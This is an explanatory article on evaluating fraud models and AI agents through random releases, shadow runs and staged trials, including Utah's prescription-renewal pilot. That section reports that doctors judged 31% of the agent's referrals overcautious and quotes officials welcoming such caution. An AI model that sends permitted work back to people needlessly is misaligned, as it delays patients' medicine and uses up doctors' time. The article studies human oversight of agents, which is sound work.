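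Suppose the champion blocks 1,000 payments in a week, and the firm releases 5% of them at random. Of the 50 released payments, 20 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment had a one-in-20 chance of release, so it stands for 20 blocked ones. *Inverse-probability weighting* means counting each case as one divided by its chance of selection:

frauds among the blocked payments ≈ 20 × 20 = 400

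honest payments refused ≈ 30 × 20 = 600

The firm can now also estimate how much fraud the champion catches. If cardholders dispute another 100 payments that the champion allowed, there were about 500 frauds in all, and the champion caught about 400 of them, or 80%. Without the releases, the firm would know only about the 100 frauds the champion missed.

These are estimates from 50 payments, so they are rough. The usual 95% interval for the fraud share is:

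40% ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) = 40% ± 13.6 percentage points

The true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26% to 54%, which means 260 to 540 frauds among the 1,000 blocked payments.

If an honest sale earns the shop $20 and a fraudulent one costs it $80, blocking saves money when more than 20% of the blocked payments are fraudulent. The whole interval is above 20%, so 50 releases are enough to show that the champion's blocks save money overall, but too few to show whether a challenger would do slightly better.

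### What a narrower estimate costs

To halve the width of the interval, the firm has to release four times as many payments and accept four times as much fraud.

| Payments released | Frauds let through | Loss at $80 each | 95% interval for the fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | $1,600 | 26% to 54% |
| 200 | 80 | $6,400 | 33% to 47% |
| 800 | 320 | $25,600 | 37% to 43% |

The net cost is lower because the firm also releases honest payments. In the first row, 30 honest sales at $20 each recover $600 of the $1,600.

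With 1,000 blocked payments a week, releasing 5% of them takes 16 weeks to reach 800 releases. Releasing 20% would take four weeks and let through the same 320 frauds in total. The slower schedule spreads the loss over more weeks, but fraud may have changed by the end of it.

Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for fraud that the firm deliberately lets through, with $10,000 as his example. At $80 a fraud, that covers 125 frauds, or about 310 releases, and gives an interval of roughly 35% to 45% for the share of released payments that are fraudulent. The shop normally bears the loss from a chargeback, so a payment firm that releases payments to improve its own model should reimburse the shops.

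### Choosing which payments to release

Releasing a flat 5% of blocked payments uses much of the budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe instead released more payments just above the cut-off score, where it was least sure, and very few with the highest scores. The next table uses invented figures to compare the two methods on the same 1,000 blocked payments.

| Score band | Blocked | Released at a flat 5% | Released at varying rates | Weight at varying rates | Estimated frauds |
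|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 600 | 30, with 6 frauds | 60 (10%), with 12 frauds | 10 | 120 |
| Well above the cut-off | 400 | 20, with 14 frauds | 10 (2.5%), with 7 frauds | 40 | 280 |

Both methods estimate 400 frauds and cost about the same, but the second gives twice as much evidence on payments just above the cut-off and less on those with the highest scores. About 20% of the payments just above the cut-off are fraudulent, which is the break-even rate for blocking, so the firm most needs evidence there. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests releasing payments that would cost less if fraudulent, so the firm could also favour small ones. Whatever rule it uses, the firm must record each payment's chance of release at the time, or it cannot calculate the weights.

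Very low release rates make the estimates unstable. If the firm releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's first estimates, which covered the previous 90 days, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period.

Releasing payments individually also lets fraudsters improve their odds by retrying. Someone who makes 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of release, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat advises releasing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session together, because repeated attempts by one person are not statistically independent. The same rule also stops a fraudster from getting another chance at release within a session, but not from starting a new session on another device.

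*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) objects that a platform cannot deliberately let known attacks through to create a control group, and it tests its own method partly by replaying past incidents. The objection is a good reason to exclude an attack in progress from random release, but a weak reason to release nothing, because most blocked payments do not belong to a known attack. The firm has to limit its conclusions to the payments that were eligible for release.

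A firm can also avoid the cost by estimating the missing outcomes statistically. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) reports that a matching method at Meta predicted the share of fraud among blocked transactions with acceptable errors in several cases. Like reject inference in lending, such a method has to extrapolate from payments that went through, so a firm would still need to release some blocked payments at random to check it.

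### How the champion shapes the challenger's data

With random releases, a firm can evaluate a challenger in shadow on both halves of the swap set. If only the challenger would block a payment, the champion lets it through and the firm learns the outcome. If only the champion would block it, the firm can use the released sample to estimate how many such payments were legitimate. As with a lender's random approvals, the same releases can be used to test any number of challengers.

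If the firm releases none of the payments the champion blocks, the champion distorts the data on which the firm trains and tests its next model. Manapat reports that when Stripe retrained a model a year later with the same method, features and amount of data, the new model performed much worse in validation and then in production. Manapat thinks fraudsters' adaptation could not explain so large a drop. The first model had blocked the most obvious frauds, so they were missing from the data for the second.

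Suppose the champion blocks every payment made through an anonymising service with a foreign card. The training data then contains none of these payments, so the challenger can't learn from it that they are risky. Shadow testing doesn't reveal this gap, because the champion is still blocking the payments. If the firm then replaces the champion with the challenger, the fraud can return.

If the firm filled in the missing outcomes by labelling every blocked payment as fraud, it would mislabel 600 honest payments in the worked example. A challenger that correctly allowed those payments would appear to have missed 600 frauds, and one that copied the champion's mistakes would score better. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) treats these false labels as a source of error that persists from one round of training to the next.

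Investigators' answers have a similar bias, because they mostly check the champion's alerts. If only the challenger flags a fraud, nobody phones the cardholder, and the payment counts as honest until the cardholder disputes it. During a short test, these correct flags can therefore look like false alarms.

In 2015, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raised the problem of combining investigators' feedback with late labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) addresses this with two models. One learns from the alerts that investigators have just checked, and the other from the much larger set of payments whose labels arrived late. The system combines their scores using a weight that the bank sets. If the bank pooled the data, 100 checked alerts a day would have almost no influence beside hundreds of thousands of older payments, although the alerts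 are the best evidence of new kinds of fraud.

Even with two models, a bank learns the outcomes only of cases that someone chose to check. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, warns that investigating only the most suspicious cases can give an insurer the wrong picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. A bank comparing two models could also reserve some of the day's 100 checks for alerts that only the challenger raised, without telling investigators which model raised them.

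### Two comparisons on live payments

Han and colleagues published an unusually detailed test of fraud models on live payments. The champion was Ant International's existing system, which used decision trees regularly refitted to new data. The two challengers were a SAINT-style neural network and the company's new model, TRIDENT-Seq, which learns from customers' payment histories. Between 8 June and 14 October 2026, the company randomly assigned about 28.2 million payments to the three models.

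For small and medium-sized merchants, the test had two stages. In the first, which ran until 2 August, all three models scored payments but none acted on the scores, because a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback. The company could then measure how much of the fraud confirmed later was in the 0.5% of payments each model had scored as riskiest. In the second stage, each model made the decisions for a separate share of payments and could intervene in 0.5% of them.

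| Model | Fraud in its riskiest 0.5%, first stage | Expected fall in fraud let through | Actual fall in chargeback rate, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 7.4% | – | – |
| SAINT-style | 16.5% | 10% | 13% (95% interval 3% to 23%) |
| TRIDENT-Seq | 29.8% | 24% | 28% (95% interval 11% to 42%) |

The third column is not in the preprint but follows from the second. The champion would have missed 92.6% of the fraud and TRIDENT-Seq 70.2%, or 24% less. The live results came close to these predictions, although the first stage counted payments and the second measured money. The fourfold gain in detection cut losses by little more than a quarter because even the best model missed most of the fraud at this small budget.

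Across all the businesses in the test, TRIDENT-Seq's chargeback rate was 38% lower than the champion's. Traffic shares changed briefly during the test, and the three models received 9.1, 10.6 and 8.6 million payments. If fraud was unusually low while one model was getting extra traffic, a pooled rate would make that model look better than it was. The smaller figure for merchants is more trustworthy because Han and colleagues also compared the models date by date for that group and still found a 26% lower rate.

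The company counted chargebacks up to 25 October, so those on the last payments had only 11 days to arrive. This cutoff affects all three models, but it would favour one better at catching the kinds of fraud cardholders report quickly.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second test at Ant International. They trained a program to imitate fraudsters' sequences of payments, then retrained two fraud detectors on artificial examples it generated. In a 30-day live test that screened the riskiest 2% of payments, the share of fraud caught rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The retrained detectors found 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 a payment. Thirty days is a short test for such a small gain,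 because about a third of fraud reports take longer than that to arrive.

The company's own researchers wrote both accounts. The first is stronger evidence, because its two stages provide a check on each other.

### Why a winning challenger can lose later

Fraudsters have had months to study the champion, but they have little reason to learn a challenger's weaknesses while it decides only a few payments. Suppose the champion limits the number of payments from one device, and fraudsters have responded by using many devices. A challenger that looks for shared delivery addresses will catch them at first, but they can start using different addresses once it decides every payment.

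Retries can also make a challenger look better than it is. Suppose the champion lets through 50% of fraudulent attempts and the challenger 40%, and every refused fraudster tries once more. A live split that assigns each payment at random will show 20% less fraud with the challenger. But out of 100 fraudsters, 75 eventually succeed if the champion handles every payment (50 at first and half of the other 50), and 64 succeed if the challenger does (40 at first and 40% of the other 60). Promoting the challenger would cut successful fraud by only about 15%. The reduction would be smaller if fraudsters learned from each refusal and got through more easily on the second try.

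Ant International assigned payments rather than people, so its results may contain some of this bias. Assigning by card or device helps only until the fraudster changes both. A firm could assign whole shops instead, but fraud varies so much between shops that the firm would need a great many.

A challenger may also outperform the champion only because it was trained on newer data. If the firm trained the champion last year and the challenger last month, it should retrain the champion on the same recent payments before comparing them. Otherwise the firm might adopt a worse method whose advantage disappears as the data ages.

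### Standing test groups and frequent replacement

Firms respond partly by continuing the test indefinitely. Stripe continuously recalculated its model's accuracy from the released payments. A firm can also leave a small share of customers with the previous champion, as lenders do, to see whether the new model still performs better. In payments, this group needs a limit on losses because fraudsters who know the old model's weaknesses can look for the customers it still covers.

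Firms also replace their models often. Stripe cut the time to train its model by more than 85%, to under two hours, and its fraud team meets weekly to discuss new methods of fraud. Over the years, Stripe has seen fraud shift from simple use of stolen cards towards rapid "card testing", in which fraudsters try many cards to find which ones work.

Training models faster does not make fraud reports arrive any sooner. A firm that replaced its model every week would be on its eighteenth version before it had 98% of the fraud reports for payments that the first one decided, so no version would get a complete test before it was replaced. The firm would have to rely on quicker evidence, such as random checks by investigators, and on being able to return to an earlier version.

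Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels alone cannot guarantee a model's current error rate. Two firms could have identical records up to today, yet all of the payments one of them approves automatically this morning might be honest and all of the other's fraudulent. Any guarantee needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change. Deng's method therefore requires that:

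error rate in random checks (upper estimate) + assumed change per day × average age of the checks ≤ permitted error rate

Suppose a firm allows fraud in up to 1% of the payments it approves automatically, and assumes that this rate can rise by at most 0.005 percentage points a day. If its checks are 90 days old on average, the rate could have risen by up to 0.45 points since then, so the upper estimate from those checks must be 0.55% or less. If they are 200 days old, the rate could have risen by a full point, so no result would be good enough. The assumed speed of change is a judgement, and a sudden new attack could exceed it.

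Fresh evidence also takes up investigators' time. Deng simulated random checks on three public datasets, assuming for the main results that fraud did not change. On one dataset, the method handled 81.3% of cases automatically, but people still had to look at 43.1% of all cases, made up of the 18.7% left for them to decide and a random sample of the automatic decisions. A random check adds work only when the method would otherwise have handled the case automatically. Doing too few checks therefore saves no work while people are still reviewing everything, and it prolongs that period, though too many checks eventually increase the total workload.

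## AI agents that have been run beside existing staff or systems

A payment firm can give the same payment to two fraud models, compare their scores and wait to see whether the cardholder disputes the charge. An AI agent carries out a whole task, such as renewing a prescription or correcting a pay record, and usually takes over from a person. American bank regulators left agents out of their 2026 guidance on models. There are detailed accounts of agent trials in prescriptions, pay records, customer support and outreach. These accounts are weaker evidence about insurance claims or bank operations, where the records and the consequences of a mistake are different.

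*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners who work on deployed systems. It found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The study covers agents that reached production, so it leaves out any that failed a trial.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

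In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a health technology company, begin a 12-month trial of an agent that renews prescriptions. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend the enforcement of some state rules while a company tests a product.

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The agent checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the agent approves it for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

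For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards, so cutover comes with the 251st patient. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and either side can end the trial at any time.

The first phase resembles a parallel run, except that doctors judge each case on the history the agent collected, so they don't work independently. If a patient has had dizzy spells since her last renewal and the agent's questions don't bring this out, the doctor sees a clean history and approves the renewal, and the case counts as agreement. The Dayforce test had the same gap because it used records copied from Phoenix.

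### What the doctors' agreement shows

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the article's percentages into requests per 1,000.

| Agent's decision | Doctor's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
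| Pass to a doctor | Thought the agent overcautious | 87 |

The doctors agreed with the agent on about 85% of all requests. After cutover, the 65 renewals they disagreed with would have reached the pharmacy without the extra information, such as a laboratory result, that the doctor wanted. The 87 overcautious referrals would have taken up a doctor's time and perhaps delayed a patient's medicine.

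The company also had a second doctor review the 65 renewals that the first had questioned. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement on the agent's renewals from 91% to 97%. But this review could only raise the rate, because the second doctor did not see the 655 renewals that the first approved and might have questioned some of them.

In most of the questioned cases, though, the second doctor disagreed with the first. Doctors evidently differ about difficult renewals, and 91% may be close to how often they agree with each other. To find out, Doctronic would need two doctors to judge the same random sample of requests without seeing each other's answers or the agent's.

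All these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. If the 91% were based on 180 renewals, the number 250 requests would produce, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 95%.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. Doctronic graded them by medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report at about three months, lists them as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and reports no serious safety incidents. Grading disagreements by consequence is better than applying a single tolerance, since one dangerous renewal matters more than 20 missing routine tests. The absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence. Doctronic must report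 any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who falls ill and goes to another clinic may never tell the company. That harm would go unrecorded, like a fraud the cardholder doesn't notice.

### A trial that outgrew its timetable

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The agreement sets the length of that phase by number of patients, which ties it to the amount of evidence but makes its duration depend on how quickly people sign up. If low numbers explain the delay, fewer than 36 patients a month joined. At that pace, the next 1,000 would take more than two years, while the agreement lasts one year.

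On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answered that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one. That answer covers only the first 250 patients, and the next 1,000 would get their medicine before a doctor looked at the case. The state continued the pilot, removed two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

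### Pass marks for later agents

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often the doctors agree with the agent, but its review section sets no figure the agent must reach. Utah set more exact terms for later agents. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose agent has prescribed acne creams and gels since 5 October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each phase. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out the terms for another agent, in a pilot that the department links to the shortage of mental health providers in most counties.

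| Agent | First phase | Second phase | Afterwards | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | No figure in the review section |
| Second agent | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" |

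The second agent can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fail both this test and Nolla's. Its 97% would pass Nolla's but fail this one, so a company's result may depend on whether a second opinion counts. Utah needs to settle that before a trial starts. Otherwise the definition could change partway through, as it did when Queensland's payroll board redefined a serious defect during testing.

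A hard stop is a case that the agent must hand to a doctor at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Requiring the agent to miss none is sensible, but how much a perfect result proves depends on how many such patients turn up. If five of the first 100 patients had a hard stop and the agent caught all five, it could still be missing almost half of them in the long run. Nolla could add invented patients with hard stops to the test, without waiting for real ones.

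Two doctors review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first phase, which could provide the comparison between doctors that Doctronic's results lack. The licensing board chose a physician to oversee the reviews, so someone the company did not select can dispute the results.

### Canada's AI assistant for pay cases

Canada uses an AI assistant on Phoenix pay cases. Alex Benay, the associate deputy minister in charge, said in June 2025 that pay advisers had been training it for a year (Glass, 2025, *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'*). The broadcaster CKOM had earlier reported several months of testing with the help of about 30 staff.

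The published figures from this work cover speed and volume, not how often the assistant was right. Benay told members of parliament that the assistant was already improving efficiency by 30%, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In a promotional video, the Government of Canada promises to cut the time for one transaction from an hour to less than ten minutes. Public Services and Procurement Canada expects advisers to spend less time on repetitive work, according to its official impact assessment.

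Progress is also hard to follow. The Government of Canada reported that its plan to apply AI and automation to 160,000 cases was 9% complete on 31 December 2025. Eight weeks later, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Progress update session, March 2026* (2026) put the figure at 83%, but by then the target was 134,000 cases and the measure was the capacity built to "close and partially close" them, due to go live in June. The update gives the change since September for every commitment except this one. An outsider can't work out how many cases the assistant has closed or how many it closed wrongly.

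The assistant's accuracy would be fairly easy to test, because the Pay Centre has a large stock of finished cases. The department could give the assistant the records as they stood before an adviser corrected them, then compare its corrections with the adviser's. Where they differed, someone would check the letter of offer or the collective agreement, since advisers make mistakes too. Accuracy matters beyond the backlog, because the parallel tests of Dayforce would not detect a wrong salary step that the assistant had entered in Phoenix.

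### Several acceptable answers

An employee is owed one amount for each fortnight, but a customer's complaint may have several good solutions, and operators can reach the same solution by different steps. One might check the delivery record before opening the customer's account, and another might do the reverse. Comparing their screens step by step would show differences that don't matter.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) calls this the "multiple paths problem". The paper describes an agent that a company introduces in three stages:

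- **Logging:** software records what human operators do on screen, and developers use the records to train the agent.
- **Copilot:** the agent proposes each action, and an operator accepts or corrects it.
- **Selective automation:** the agent takes some actions alone. A person can continue to approve the closing of each case until the agent is reliable enough at recognising that the work is finished.

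The second stage measures the acceptance rate, the share of the agent's proposals that operators accept. This works well when a case has multiple valid paths, because an operator can accept a sensible step that she would not have taken herself. But an operator with a queue of customers may accept a passable suggestion because correcting it takes longer, as a clerk may when confirming a draft booking. In a small random share of cases, the company could hide the agent's proposal until the operator has chosen her own action, then have a colleague judge any differences without knowing which choice was the agent's.

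Judging actions separately also lets the company choose when to hand over each one. It can let the agent look up orders on its own in the first month and leave refunds with staff for a year, much as Zalando moved its returns software one function at a time.

### The same case, decided twice

An agent may decide the same case differently on two occasions, which limits how closely anything can match its decisions. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) addresses this problem in replacing the large language model behind an outreach agent with a smaller one. The team recorded every decision the agent made in real use, together with the exact input, then gave the smaller model the same inputs and compared its decisions with the recorded ones.

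The team also ran the original model again on 150 of the recorded cases to see how often it repeated its own decisions, a rate the team calls the "noise floor". If, for example, the original repeats its own decision in 92% of cases and the smaller model matches it in 90%, most of the smaller model's differences may be no more than the original's own variation. Without the noise floor, a 10% difference would look like a serious fault. The noise floor works like a tolerance in payroll, except that the team measures it instead of choosing it.

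A model can make the same mistake every time, so self-agreement doesn't show that the original is right. The team therefore added a second condition, in which people judged the decisions without knowing which model had made them.

Storing the exact inputs avoids the mismatches that later corrections to records cause in payroll tests. But the comparison covered only 880 of the 1,604 cases set aside for it. The other 45%, which are probably among the more complicated cases, had inputs too long for the smaller model's setup. A high match rate on the 880 would be good evidence for using the smaller model on short cases, but not on all cases.

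### When the model changes during the run

Lenders and payment firms retrain their own models, so they know when it happens. A firm that builds an agent on another company's language model may have less control. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of production agents rely on instructions to an unmodified off-the-shelf model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions, organisations rewrite their instructions, and the documents an agent consults change. The last two can alter an agent's answers even if the supplier changes nothing.

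Utah's pilot shows how this can happen for good reasons. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found 31% of the agent's referrals overcautious. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but probably also lead to more renewals that doctors question. The 91% figure would then describe an agent no longer in use. The agreement's review section relies on a count of patients and has no rule for restarting the count after such a change.

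In their data sheet, state officials described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). The article also reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned that suppliers may change a tool significantly after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received.

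One remedy is to test each new version on old cases before using it. The engineers who built *AURA* (2026), a set of agents that diagnose faults in recommendation systems, treat the agents' instructions as versioned software and compare each new version with past results before upgrading. A company that has completed a shadow run already has the cases it needs for such tests. The method works best for single decisions. If the new version of a prescription agent asks the patient a different question, the old record contains no answer to it, and the company has to go back to live cases.

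### The FCA's supervised trials

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms test AI under supervision through a scheme called AI Live Testing, which opened for applications in July 2025. Firms had told the FCA that regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills were stalling promising prototypes, and that they lacked guidance on measuring qualities such as robustness.

To join the FCA's AI Live Testing, a firm must show that it has a material use for AI in financial services, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open* (2025). The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) adds that the prototype must be mature and close to launch. The trial has three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's testing framework, and testing of the system itself. The FCA looks at the whole system in its setting, including the risks of the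 particular use, the role of staff, the firm's evaluation methods, and the controls on the model's inputs and outputs.

This scope is sensible because TSB's failure arose between components that had each passed some test. But in the call for applications, the FCA doesn't set an agreement rate that firms must reach or ask them to run the system beside staff first. A single pass mark is unlikely to suit every use, from customer messages to fraud alerts, but the FCA could still ask each firm to publish its own before testing begins.

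The first group of firms joined in October 2025. The 2025 terms allowed each group about six months, but the second was due to test from April 2026 to the end of the year. The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026) reports that the second group includes agentic AI and that an evaluation report should follow in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice before the end of 2026.

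### Guidance on length and exit

Researchers have gone further than these regulators in recommending a shadow run. Koch and Wellbrock call shadow mode "the most important discipline" in their 90-day plan for a company's first agent. They expect it to reveal missing data, fragile connections to other software, needless referrals to staff, and employees' unrecorded corrections. The shadow run takes up only part of the 90 days, which is long enough to test a common task such as sorting service requests but not work with a year-end.

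*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends shadow running for high-risk uses, with outputs "recorded but not acted upon initially". The word "initially" does not specify how long this period should last. For features that influence what users do, the paper suggests a limited rollout with stopping criteria the organisation sets beforehand.

In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish a report or announcement every quarter. Each one should give the date of any move to a new phase and the "benchmark performances that triggered" it. It should also compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to a measured rate of disagreement among reviewers, and describe the cases behind the disagreements. These terms are better than a fixed number of weeks because a reader could check whether a company's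 results justified each move.

Utah states the size of each phase in advance, and Doctronic has published agreement rates, but no error rates from after cutover appear to have been published so far for any of Utah's agents or for Canada's pay assistant. Utah also has not published its reason for setting the limits at 100 and 250 cases.

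## Working out a parallel run for an AI agent

Nobody can judge whether Utah's limits of 100 and 250 cases are sensible without knowing what risk the state was willing to accept. A company that first decides how much risk it will accept can work out how many cases it needs, and can state afterwards what the trial established.

In this invented example, a company's one accounts clerk checks 1,000 supplier invoices a week, at about two minutes each. The company has built an AI agent to do the same job. Like the invoice agent that Koch and Wellbrock sketch, it compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and it cannot change a supplier's details. During the parallel run, the clerk and the agent each decide whether to approve or hold every invoice. The clerk decides without seeing the agent's answer, and the company pays only what the clerk approves. The company calls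 an error serious if acting on it would cost more than £5,000, for example by paying a large bill twice.

### How many invoices

No trial can prove that the agent never makes a serious error, but a clean one puts an upper limit on how often it does. If the agent makes a serious error in a share p of invoices, the chance of seeing none in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

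(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 invoices, or three weeks' work, pass without a serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. Medicines regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models.

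At 1,000 invoices a week, a 0.1% rate of serious errors still allows one a week. An agent that made one every two weeks would have about a 22% chance of processing 3,000 invoices without a serious error.

The bound also depends on the mix of invoices. If only three of the 3,000 were seriously wrong and the agent held all three, the company has learned little about how the agent would cope with a wave of fraud. The company can test this by adding made-up bad invoices. If it adds 60 and the agent catches them all, the agent probably misses no more than about 5% of such cases. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents built by language models, includes an invoice task that has 60 scored invoices and keeps several types of fault out of the examples available during development. The company should do the same, because developers who know which faults are coming will prepare the agent only for those.

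### When errors come from the same supplier

The rule of three assumes that each invoice is a separate piece of evidence. But if the agent misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices, it will probably misread all of them. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 150 suppliers, 20 from each. The *intra-cluster correlation* measures how alike the results are within a supplier, from 0 (no more alike than any other invoices) to 1 (all the same). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, which comes from survey research. With a correlation of 0.5:

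design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

independent cases ≈ 3,000 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 286

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 286 ≈ 1%

The bound is now ten times weaker. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number of cases in the formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between suppliers. The table gives both.

| Correlation within a supplier | Independent cases | Rough bound | Beta-binomial bound |
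|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,034 | 0.29% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 286 | 1.05% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The company won't know the correlation beforehand. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research on medical trials showing that pilots are usually too small to estimate it precisely. A cautious company would therefore plan for a high value, such as 0.5.

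Extending the parallel run with the same suppliers hardly helps. Another three weeks would double the number of invoices to 6,000 but raise the number of independent cases only from 286 to 293. If the extra 3,000 invoices came from 150 other suppliers, there would be 571 independent cases. The company can get this variety by giving the agent past invoices from suppliers who bill only occasionally.

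Running the agent repeatedly on the same invoices adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgements of one item by the same language model were worth between one and two independent judgements. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, but they do not count as new cases.

### Which weeks

A three-week run also covers only a small part of the year. If suppliers send their rebate notes in one week of each quarter, a run that starts on an arbitrary date has about a 3 in 13 chance, or 23%, of including that week. The company can make sure the run includes it by choosing the dates to match.

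A company can't schedule events that arrive at random. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier sends an invoice with new bank details once a quarter on average. By the rule of three, the parallel run would need to last 39 weeks to have a 95% chance of including at least one such invoice.

Replaying old cases is much quicker. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats exhaustive testing as generally infeasible and recommends choosing representative cases, boundary cases, foreseeable misuse, and rare failures with large consequences. The company could load last December's invoices, with the orders and delivery records as they stood then, and add invented fraud attempts. Like a payroll rerun, a replay tests the agent's decisions better than it tests how the office works with the agent.

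### Invoices the agent and the clerk decide differently

After two weeks, the agent and the clerk have each decided the same 2,000 invoices and disagree on 120. A manager checks the disputed invoices against the orders, contracts and delivery records, without knowing who made which decision. She finds that the agent was right on 75 and the clerk on 45.

If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about 60. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising the actual split is:

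χ² = (75 − 45)² ÷ (75 + 45) = 900 ÷ 120 = 7.5

A value of 7.5 or more would arise by chance only about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006), so the agent is probably the more accurate of the two. Its estimated advantage is 30 invoices in 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points (95% interval about 0.4 to 2.6). The formula is unreliable when there are few differences. With fewer than 20, *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* instead uses a "mid-p" version of the test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake found to perform well in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013).

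The number of suppliers also matters. If the 120 differences came from 30 suppliers, and each supplier's four differences all went the same way, they would count as only 30 independent cases. The test value would fall to about 1.9 (p ≈ 0.17), a result chance could easily produce.

The test uses only the invoices on which the two disagreed. The other 1,880 could include any number that both got wrong.

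| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | Unknown | 75 |
| **Agent wrong** | 45 | Unknown |

Shared errors are likely when the clerk and the agent follow the same faulty instructions. *TRACE* (2026) describes an invoice for $45,000. The written procedure required invoices to go to the procurement team only if they were for $50,000 or more, but the company had lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the document. The agent followed the procedure, did not act on a database field indicating that this supplier needed a procurement review, and judged the invoice fit to proceed. A clerk working from the same document would probably have agreed with the agent.

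Such cases, like the employee on the wrong salary step in the Dayforce test, are found only if somebody checks a random sample of the matches. Suppose the manager checks 300 of the 1,880 matches and finds six where both the agent and the clerk were wrong. That 2% rate suggests about 38 shared errors in all, which brings the agent's total to about 83 errors (4.2%) and the clerk's to about 113 (5.7%). The agent still makes fewer errors than the clerk, but both make more than the disagreements alone would suggest.

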